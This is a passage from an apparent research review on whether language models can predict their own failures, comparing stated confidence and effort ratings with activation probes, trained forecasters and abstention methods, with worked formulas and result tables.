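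These results are compatible with finding almost no self-knowledge about correctness. The second character of a reply depends on which of many acceptable words a model picks, which the question alone hardly constrains, whereas whether the reply is right depends heavily on the question. Binder and colleagues also suggest a mechanism, self-simulation, in which the model internally works out its reply and then reads off the property. This would help little in predicting errors, because even a perfect simulation would only produce the answer "isolationism", with no indication that it is wrong.

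Later attempts to find such an advantage have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their replies, and models trained on each other's behaviour did just as well. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanations than from explanations by outside models, even stronger ones. Some of that advantage may come from access to the model's hidden reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which have no hidden reasoning, also showed an advantage. Neither study concerns whether a model's answers are correct.

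### What a narrow report has to beat

Moran and Whiting asked only whether a model could answer. A report of effort or familiarity might contain private knowledge that a yes or no lacks, especially after the task, when the model is describing its own attempt. Such a report counts as self-knowledge only if it predicts the model's failures better than outsiders can with the same material.

A self-report should be tested against an average of outside difficulty ratings from several models or several requests, rather than a single rating. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study, self-reported effort still added a little to the prediction after they controlled for difficulty ratings from Claude Opus 4.7. But any single rating is noisy, so a second noisy measure of the same difficulty would also add a little. Averaging the outside ratings leaves little noise for the self-report to correct.

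Swapping the reports is a more direct test. For two models A and B that have rated the same questions, the advantage of self-report is

½ × [AUROC(A's report, A's results) + AUROC(B's report, B's results)] − ½ × [AUROC(B's report, A's results) + AUROC(A's report, B's results)]

If effort ratings reflect only shared difficulty, this is about zero. Bhattacharyya and colleagues already have effort ratings from twelve models (66 pairs) on the same questions, so the calculation would need no new replies. A positive result could simply mean that A had seen its own answer before rating its effort and B hadn't, since a visibly muddled answer would be a clue to anyone. To check this, a third model should read A's answer and estimate the effort from it.

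A report that fails these tests can still be useful as a substitute for an outside rating because it is easier to get, and it may be the only option when the model is stronger than any available rater. Even if it reflects only the difficulty that models share, it can help someone decide which answers to check. It doesn't help with choosing between models. For example, if two models each get 70% of questions right and report high effort on the same 30%, their ratings give no reason to use one rather than the other.

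## Reading the forecast from internal activations, and training models to forecast

A model computes all its replies, including its stated confidence, from its activations. If that confidence is a poor guide to failure, either the activations contain little information about success, or they contain it but the stated confidence doesn't reflect it. Probes help tell these cases apart. The distinction matters for narrow reports because a better question can only draw out information that the network has. The evidence comes from open models, since fitting a probe requires access to the network.

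### Building a probe

For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer of the network computes a list of several thousand numbers. To predict success before the attempt, researchers save the list for the last token of the prompt, by which point the network has processed the whole question but written nothing. They let the model answer, label each prompt as a success or a failure, and fit a formula that predicts the label from the saved numbers.

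Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest formulas. If h is the list for one prompt, then

w = (average h among successes) − (average h among failures)

score = w · (h − m) / ‖w‖

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score means that a new prompt lies towards the successes. Other researchers fit a logistic regression on h, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. In both cases they choose the layer on one set of questions and test on another, because the best of many layers on the test questions would partly be the luckiest.

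Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per component would require over 60,000 labelled questions for Llama 3.1 8B, whose lists have 4,096 numbers. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes worked well with 160 questions, and with 2,560 they matched probes fitted on 48,540. A difference between two averages needs less data than an ordinary regression, which has to estimate all the weights jointly.

### Mathematics and programming problems

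In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to predict success in mathematics and programming. Their training sets ranged from 458 programming problems to 6,000 problems from the MATH benchmark. For comparison, they fitted predictors that used only the question's length or word frequencies. The table gives AUROCs. Success means a correct single attempt for the first two models, a correct majority answer out of five for GPT-OSS, and, for programming problems, at least one working program out of five.

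| Model and task | Success rate | Probe | Word frequencies | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, medium reasoning | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, high reasoning | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
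| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probes usually beat word frequencies, but in programming their lead was small or absent. A probe's AUROC of 0.91 is not strong evidence of self-knowledge when counting words gives 0.86.

GPT-OSS's failures became harder to predict as it reasoned for longer. The 0.64 is uncertain because it averages three mathematics tests, and one of them, the 2025 AIME competition, has only 30 problems, of which GPT-OSS failed two at the highest reasoning setting. But the decline also appears on 2,975 problems from another mathematics competition, where the rank correlation between the probe's prediction and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

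Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that long reasoning makes information about success harder for a linear probe to extract. On the three tests, a small neural network recovered much of the loss, with an AUROC of 0.76 at the highest setting, but on the competition problems its correlation was only 0.11. Word frequencies also became less predictive there, falling from 0.42 to 0.25, so the probe's lead hardly changed. The simpler explanation is that failures became harder to predict from the question by any method, possibly because success after long reasoning depends more on what happens during the reasoning.

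The competition problems also have difficulty scores based on the results of secondary-school students. Probes predicted these scores with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 when they predicted the model's own success rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the student scores come from many students, while GPT-OSS's success rates come from five attempts per problem and are noisy. Even so, the activations clearly contain a good estimate of what people find hard. But at every reasoning level, the probe fitted to GPT-OSS's own results predicted its failures better than the students' actual scores did.

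### Probes against stated confidence

Unlike Lugoloobi and colleagues, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked their models for a forecast on the same questions they used for the probe. Six models gave a percentage before answering. The researchers fitted the probe on a set of trivia questions and tested it on that set and five others without refitting. They also fitted a regression to an outside description of each question, a list of numbers from an OpenAI model that summarises the question's meaning. The table averages the AUROCs over the six models.

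| Test questions | Stated confidence | Outside description | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The probe beat stated confidence in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set, but stated confidence was a weak baseline. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.499 and 0.502 on four of the sets, which would happen if the model gave nearly the same percentage every time. On arithmetic, the stated confidence of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, beat the probe, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.84.

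The outside description did slightly better than the probe on trivia, and the probe did better only on new subjects. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations contain information about the model's own competence, but they did not try another model's activations. Ashuach and colleagues did, and found that a model's own activations had no consistent advantage across all questions. The probe may therefore be detecting how obscure a question is, which most models would represent similarly.

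None of the three predictors worked on the math problems in GSM8K. Lugoloobi and colleagues could predict success in mathematics with probes fitted on mathematics, so the trivia probe was evidently not detecting a general sign of success.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared a probe with stated confidence in two reasoning models answering factual questions. They fitted the probe on trivia, using activations from between the model's reasoning and its answer. Stated confidence had the advantage of coming after the answer, but the probe still had better AUROC, calibration error and Brier score for both models on all four benchmarks.

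*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about future events using news articles. EF-8B had been trained for this task, but the two GLM models had not. In this paper, stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its answer will turn out to be right. The probes use activations from the models' reasoning as well as from the prompt. The table shows results from both papers.

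| Model | Questions | Stated confidence, AUROC | Probe, AUROC | Stated confidence, calibration error | Probe, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | EntityQuestions (facts) | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | NQ-open (web searches) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | future events | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | future events | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
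| EF-8B | future events | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

A fitted predictor is usually better calibrated because it was fitted to labels, but labels don't explain all of the improvement here. A probe fitted on trivia questions, 73% of which Qwen answered correctly, remained almost perfectly calibrated on EntityQuestions, where Qwen answered only 27% correctly. On NQ-open, Qwen gave a usable confidence score in only 72% of its attempts, so the two AUROCs are based on somewhat different sets of answers.

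The GLM results include attempts where the model wrote its answer or a probability while reasoning. Without those attempts, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.07 to 0.15) and 0.06 for GLM-4.7-Flash (−0.01 to 0.11).

With EF-8B, the probe ranked answers no better than the model's stated percentages did, perhaps because training had already taught the model to use what it knew when stating a percentage. Both scores may also partly reflect whether the articles in the prompt contained the answer. EF-8B was right about 90% of the time when they did and about 30% of the time when they didn't. With an overall success rate of 37%, knowing only whether the articles contained the answer would give an AUROC of roughly 0.63.

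### Why the stated number leaves information out

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one probe that predicts a model's accuracy and another that predicts the confidence it will state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence, but their weights pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. The model seems to compute its stated confidence largely separately from its information about whether it is right.

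Perpendicular weights do not make the two predictions unrelated, however. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance of the predictions is

w₁ᵀ Σ w₂

This can be large even when w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, because different activations tend to rise and fall together. The angle between them therefore cannot show how much the stated number leaves out. The AUROCs above are better evidence.

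Stated confidence may instead reflect the model's willingness to commit to an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes experiments by Kumaran in which models gave an answer and stated their confidence in it, then decided whether to submit the answer or abstain. Across several models, the stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness.

### When probes lose

Two results seem to contradict the probes' success. In *Knowing Without Naming*, P(True) and disagreement among 20 sampled answers each predicted naming failures better than a probe did. Sam and colleagues compared their follow-up questions with activations, using small neural networks for both, and each method did better in three of six comparisons.

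Timing partly explains the first result. The probe used only the definition, while P(True) judged a word the model had already produced. Processing the question again with an answer attached can produce information that was not yet there at the end of the question. The amount of data may also matter, since Xi and colleagues fitted their probe on about four times as many questions as the naming experiment had words.

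The self-reports also differ in form, because the model does not write P(True) as a number. The written recognition ratings in the same experiment did no better than chance, so P(True) can beat a probe even if probes beat written percentages.

In the comparison by Sam and colleagues, activations scored higher than the follow-up questions on the hate-speech dataset DHate (0.98 against 0.87 for LLaMA3-8B) but lower on HaluEval (0.60 against 0.69). On CommonsenseQA, activations had an AUROC of 0.91 for LLaMA3-8B but exactly 0.50 for LLaMA3-70B, where the follow-up questions reached 0.96. A score of exactly 0.50 suggests that the predictor gave every question the same prediction. If so, the predictor failed to fit, and the score isn't evidence that the larger model's activations lacked the information. With at most 5,000 labels, it is also easier to fit a predictor to the roughly fifty probabilities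 from the follow-up questions than to thousands of activations.

Predictors that use the whole attempt can do much better than those that use only the question. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built a small network called Gnosis that uses the final-layer activations for every token of the prompt and answer, along with the attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. They trained it on about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 on competition mathematics, 0.87 on trivia and 0.80 on exam questions. A probe on the last token of the answer had 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69 on the same tests.

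Gnosis was nearly as accurate after 40% of the output as at the end. Li and colleagues did not find similar early accuracy for web-searching agents, perhaps because those agents often changed direction late, while a mathematical solution may go wrong earlier. Early predictions could also be accurate because they reflect how hard the problem is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, early in the reasoning, activations did little to improve predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, though they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

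A version of Gnosis trained only on Qwen3-1.7B also worked on larger models in the same family. Its AUROC on the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics was 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on that model. Most of what Gnosis detects is therefore common to the family. Ghasemabadi and Niu compared Gnosis with other models acting as judges and with token probabilities, but not with the models' stated confidence, so the experiment does not show how much a self-report would have missed.

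Access to the model's reasoning doesn't guarantee a better prediction. For EF-8B, probes at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as the probe late in the reasoning. Xi and colleagues probed the model after its reasoning, but their probe still mostly distinguished questions the model knew from those it didn't. When distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question, the probe had an AUROC of 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer appeared.

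### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A probe leaves the model unchanged, but researchers can also train the network itself to forecast, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK). Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models, each with an added output, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering. The trained outputs had a correlation of 0.73 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the percentages that the untrained models stated. The 0.04 may understate what the models could report, because the researchers gave even the chat models plain text without the usual conversation format and allowed no reasoning.

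What the trained outputs had learned depended on the question. Yax and colleagues defined accuracy as the probability the model gives to the correct option. They defined consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all are equal. Suppose that A is the correct option:

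| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

On medical subjects left out of its training, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, they correlated 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test was much closer to the training data, which left out easy multiplication but included harder multiplication and easy addition. The medical and scientific tests used whole subjects that the training had not covered, such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic made forecasts about science or medicine, those forecasts also followed consistency. For individual questions, too, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the forecast matched consistency.

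A forecast based on how consistently the model answers misses errors that the model makes consistently. It would be the same for the first two questions in the table. Suppose that on unfamiliar subjects the model is right on 80% of the questions where it strongly favours one option. If consistency is the only information available, the forecast with the lowest squared error is 80% for all of these questions, including the 20% that the model gets wrong every time. Training with more labels from other subjects would not change this. In the medical test, Qwen's forecasts never fell below 25%, the success rate of guessing, although its chance of answering correctly was much lower than that on many questions.

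On questions similar to its training data, a model can forecast better by learning which kinds of question it gets wrong. Yax and colleagues compare this to what an outside observer could learn from the model's record, which would explain why it does not carry over to new subjects. The models can use consistency on any question, and they learned to do so earlier in training.

Yax and colleagues suspect that consistent errors may be undetectable from inside a network, because it can represent a false belief as firmly as a true one. That can't be true of every such error, since Qwen2.5-72B kept answering "isolationism" but always picked "unilateralism" from a list. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) also reports that probes picked the correct option more often than the models did. But those probes were trained on labelled answers from each benchmark,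 so they may partly have learned patterns in the questions.

Xi and colleagues trained a model to state a probe's confidence scores as its own. They sampled answers from a reasoning model, replaced each stated confidence score with the probe's score, and trained the base version of the model on the edited text. For example, when asked which UK city was the first European City of Culture, Qwen wrongly answered York with a confidence of 85, which the researchers changed to 66. The trained model's calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.02 on trivia and from 0.54 to 0.11 on other benchmarks. The new scores can still be above 50 for wrong answers, as in the York example.

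### Room for better questions

The gap between probes and stated percentages suggests that a better question might improve the forecasts, at least in these models, but a question about effort, ability or familiarity would not necessarily close it. Training on labels determines which of thousands of activations a probe uses, and in what direction. Someone wording a question can't control in the same way which activations the reply depends on.

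A question about difficulty or effort might draw on the wrong information. The activations Lugoloobi and colleagues studied contained a better estimate of how hard a problem is for students than of whether the model would solve it. As GPT-OSS reasoned more, its output length followed student difficulty more closely, and it wrote at length even on problems it could reliably solve. An effort rating that followed the same estimate would also be high on those problems. The written recognition rating in *Knowing Without Naming* is a narrow report that missed available information, since a probe could predict naming failures from the definition alone.

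Researchers could test directly whether effort ratings contain information from a model's activations that its confidence leaves out. Nine of the models that Bhattacharyya and colleagues studied are open, so researchers could fit a probe to each and apply it to the questions the model has already rated. If effort ratings correlate, within a single task, with the part of the probe's score that confidence doesn't predict, they contain some of that information.

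## Using the forecasts to decide when not to answer

The simplest way to act on a forecast of failure is not to answer. In *selective prediction*, a system answers only the questions whose score reaches a cut-off and leaves the rest to a person or another model. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those questions. A stricter cut-off lowers coverage and usually raises selective accuracy. Plotting selective accuracy against coverage for every cut-off gives an accuracy–coverage curve.

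Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and rates its chance of success on each as high, medium or low.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Rated medium or high | 70% | 44 | 26 | 63% |
| Rated high | 40% | 32 | 8 | 80% |

With one prompt, the model declines only the questions it rates low, and with another it also declines those it rates medium. The second prompt raises selective accuracy (accuracy on the questions answered) by 17 points, but the model gives 12 fewer right answers. Its ratings are identical under both prompts, so the gain comes only from answering fewer questions. Two prompts can be compared fairly either at equal coverage, where the model answers the same share of questions, or over the whole curve of accuracy against coverage.

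### Cut-offs that guarantee an error rate

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best rule for declining to answer when the harms of errors and refusals are known. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv pointed out that these harms are often hard to quantify, for example when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. They let the user choose a maximum error rate instead. Their method scores each image by the classifier's highest output probability, then uses labelled images to find a cut-off that meets that limit even after allowing for chance variation in the sample. With a limit of 1%, a classifier that was wrong on 6.5% of images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark could answer 79% of them with an error rate of 0.9%.

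The allowance for luck is easiest to calculate when the labelled sample contains no errors above the cut-off. If the true error rate is b, the chance of m right answers in a row is (1 − b)^m. Setting this equal to a small probability δ gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

b = 1 − δ^(1/m)

To be 95% sure that the error rate is at most 5%, someone needs 59 answered questions without an error, and for 1% they need 299. Searching over many cut-offs requires somewhat more questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar rule for language models that works with any uncertainty score, which would include effort ratings. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the system may then be able to answer few questions. The guarantee also assumes that future questions resemble the labelled ones.

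### When the questions change

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a small language model on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, then tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and a dataset it had never seen. The model was more overconfident on the unfamiliar questions than on the familiar ones, so a single confidence cut-off let through too many wrong answers to the unfamiliar ones.

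To address this, they trained a *calibrator* to predict whether the model's answer is right. It was a random forest with seven features: the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the model's five highest answer probabilities. Half of its 3,200 training examples came from SQuAD, and the other half came from a third dataset, different from the unfamiliar one used in the test.

| Score used for the cut-off | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
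|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48% | 21% |
| Own probability, after also training the model on the third dataset | 52% | 23% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 54% | 27% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56% | 29% |
| Average probability over 30 runs | 57% | 30% |
| Perfect selection | 75% | 67% |

The calibrator closed about 29% of the gap between the model's own probability and perfect selection at 80% accuracy, but only 18% at 90%. The labelled examples from the third dataset were more useful for training the calibrator than for training the model itself. Averaging the model's probability over 30 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off, did slightly better than the calibrator without using any of those labels, but it took 30 times as much computation.

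Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, score a model and its predictor as a pair. Scoring the predictor alone would favour a model that always fails, because its failures are perfectly predictable. Their main measure is coverage, the largest share of questions the pair can answer while keeping its error rate below 5%, 10% or 20%. They combined 41 models with 12 simple predictors that saw only the text of the question. Most of the predictors were barely better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. Some pairs had good coverage at 80% accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, partly because the best model was already right 75% of the time. Coverage dropped sharply at 90% and was close to zero for targets above 95%. The pairs also did worse on a benchmark that the predictors had not been trained on. A model's own confidence could be scored the same way, but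 the published baselines don't include it.

### Reflecting before answering

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether six models would decline the right questions more often on the study's hard tasks if they first rated their effort. In the *forced* condition, the model had to answer everything. In the *baseline* condition, it could decline. In the other four conditions, it first rated its confidence, its expected effort, its ability or all three, and then chose whether to answer. These ratings came before the attempt, unlike the post-task ratings in the main study.

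The table gives the published selective accuracies for Claude and DeepSeek. The coverage figures are estimates that combine the published refusal rates for nine tasks, weighted by approximate task size.

| Condition | Claude, coverage | Claude, selective accuracy | DeepSeek, coverage | DeepSeek, selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | 100% | 28.2% | 100% | 38.2% |
| Baseline | 86% | 32.2% | 79% | 44.4% |
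| Confidence | 75% | 35.2% | 77% | 45.7% |
| Effort | 68% | 39.4% | 75% | 46.9% |
| Ability | 69% | 37.4% | 77% | 46.2% |
| All three | 69% | 41.5% | 73% | 53.4% |

The figures in the last row are probably too high. Weighting the published accuracies for each task in the same way reproduces the first five rows to within half a point, but gives only about 37% for Claude and 48% for DeepSeek after all three ratings. DeepSeek's 53.4% would also mean that it got 39 of every 100 questions right while declining a quarter of them, but it got only 38 right when it answered them all.

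Most of effort's lead over confidence in selective accuracy disappears when the model answers the same number of questions under both ratings. Claude declined about 32 questions in 100 after rating effort and 25 after rating confidence. If it had answered seven of those 32, chosen at random, its selective accuracy would have been about 36%, one point higher than after rating confidence. Choosing the best seven would have raised it to 38%. For DeepSeek, the lead disappears entirely if it answers enough of the declined questions, chosen at random, to match coverage.

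More than four fifths of Claude's extra refusals were on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where it declined 67% after rating effort and 36% after rating confidence. Claude got only 4% of these questions right when forced to answer, so it lost very few correct answers by declining them. But it got 3% right among those it still answered, so it was no better at picking out the ones it could solve. The improvement looks more genuine on obscure factual questions. Per 100 questions, Claude gave about 19 right and 24 wrong answers after rating confidence, and 20 right and 19 wrong after rating effort.

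### Better forecasts or more refusals

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report an F1 score, which treats each refusal as a prediction of failure. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of refusals that would have been wrong answers, and the share of would-be wrong answers that the model declined. F1 doesn't solve the coverage problem, because on hard tasks it rewards declining more. If a model has accuracy a when forced to answer, declining every question gives

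F1 = 2(1 − a) / (2 − a)

This is 0.84 for Claude and 0.76 for DeepSeek, higher than either model scored in any condition.

The area under the accuracy–coverage curve is a better test of the forecasts. To calculate it, the researchers ranked the questions by the pre-task rating and averaged selective accuracy over every level of coverage, ignoring what the model decided to do.

| Model | F1 after confidence | F1 after effort | Area, confidence | Area, effort | Area, average of all three |
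|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Five of the six models had a higher F1 when they rated effort than when they rated confidence, but effort ranked the questions better for only two, Gemini and Llama. Claude seemed to benefit most even though effort was its worse forecast, apparently because the effort question led it to decline more readily.

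By contrast, Gemini's effort ratings were clearly better than its confidence ratings, but it declined only about 2% of the questions in either condition. Its selective accuracy rose from 52.4% when it was forced to answer every question to 52.8% after it rated confidence, 53.0% after it rated effort and 53.2% after it gave all three ratings. Llama's effort ratings were also better than its confidence ratings, yet its decisions about when to answer got worse. It declined 29% of the obscure factual questions after rating confidence and only 9% after rating effort.

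The average of the three ratings beat confidence for every model except Claude, but averaging three wordings of the confidence question might have done as well. The areas also pool very different tasks. Sorting questions only by the model's success rate on each task would give an area of about 0.46 for Claude and 0.48 for Llama. Llama's confidence and effort ratings both do worse than that, so its gain from effort could come entirely from separating hard tasks from easy ones.

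### Why a model may not act on its rating

To decide whether to decline a question, a model estimates its chance of success and compares that estimate with a cut-off. A prompt can change either step. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) separated the two steps on multiple-choice factual questions. GPT-4o behaved as if it needed about 77% confidence to answer. It declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything.

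GPT-4o's output probabilities were much more informative, with an AUROC of 0.90. In the bell-curve model used earlier, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest probabilities would give an accuracy of about 94%. The comparison is a little unfair because the prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, which gave GPT-4o another reason to decline. The prompt's wording also affected how often Gemma 3 27B declined. With the original prompt, it hardly responded to a stated cut-off, but with most of 20 paraphrases, it declined over 80% of questions when the cut-off was 100%.

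A model's stated confidence often predicts whether it will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a median difference in AUROC of 0.13 between the two predictions for four models without hidden reasoning. Such a model acts on its confidence rating, but the rating is a weak guide to correctness.

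Other models ignore the stakes when deciding whether to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining scores 0. By the same reasoning as for the programming contracts, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models about penalties from 0.1 to 100, but the models still answered almost everything. Telling them to use their confidence to decide changed little. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, models' decisions about contracts followed their stated percentages much more closely, so this failure depends on the models or the set-up.

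Wang and colleagues then applied the formula to the models' stated confidence themselves, instead of leaving the models to decide when to decline. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved all ten models' scores (GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09). But all ten scores were still negative, so declining every question would have been better. An outside cut-off can correct a model's unwillingness to decline, but correcting for its overconfidence requires labels or a much stricter cut-off.

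Training a model to decline doesn't necessarily make it better at choosing which questions to decline, either. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied TruthRL, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and scores refusals as zero. They compared it with taking the model without this training and refusing whenever its semantic entropy passed a cut-off, with both methods answering the same share of questions. About 84% of TruthRL's refusals would have been wrong answers, compared with about 85% of refusals under the cut-off. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from more accurate answers.

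Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and decided when they should decline by applying a separate cut-off to a probe's score. This method's average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The cut-off can also still be adjusted after training, whereas TruthRL's coverage (the share of questions it answers) barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for declining.

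### Choosing a method in practice

Without labels, a deployer can control what share of the model's answers to accept, but not the error rate among them. A deployer with enough staff to check a fifth of the answers can send them the lowest-rated fifth, even if the ratings aren't accurate probabilities. It makes sense to start with one confidence question. Asking for effort and ability ratings in the same reply takes little extra computation and may improve the ranking, especially across mixed tasks. In either case, the deployer should apply the cut-off outside the model rather than let the model decide when not to answer.

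Pre-task forecasts make most sense when an attempt takes a lot of time or compute, such as an hour of work by a coding agent, or is hard to undo. When an attempt takes little time or compute, it is usually better to get the answer first and then check it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that when a small Qwen model verified its own answers to science questions, the error rate at 80% coverage was 27%, compared with 37% using a score based on the likelihood of the answer. On a test of common misconceptions, though, a different likelihood score did better than self-verification. Fifty follow-up questions or twenty repeated answers are harder to justify for a quick task unless errors have serious consequences.

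A few hundred labelled answers are enough to choose between two or three ratings and set a cut-off for a moderate error target. With a few thousand, a predictor is worth fitting, and the deployer can also train a probe if the model is open. The deployer should include several kinds of question in the training data, as Kamath and colleagues did, and collect new labels whenever the model or its users' questions change.

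The cost of an error determines whether to answer at all. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a simple measure of value per question:

value = coverage × (selective accuracy − τ)

The cut-off τ is λ / (1 + λ). If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, τ is 50%. Claude's selective accuracy on the hard tasks stayed below 50% in every condition, even after it reflected on effort, so a deployer facing that penalty would have had a net loss from letting Claude choose which questions to answer. A stricter cut-off set from outside the model might leave a smaller set of questions worth answering. If the labelled data contain no such set, a person has to check every answer.
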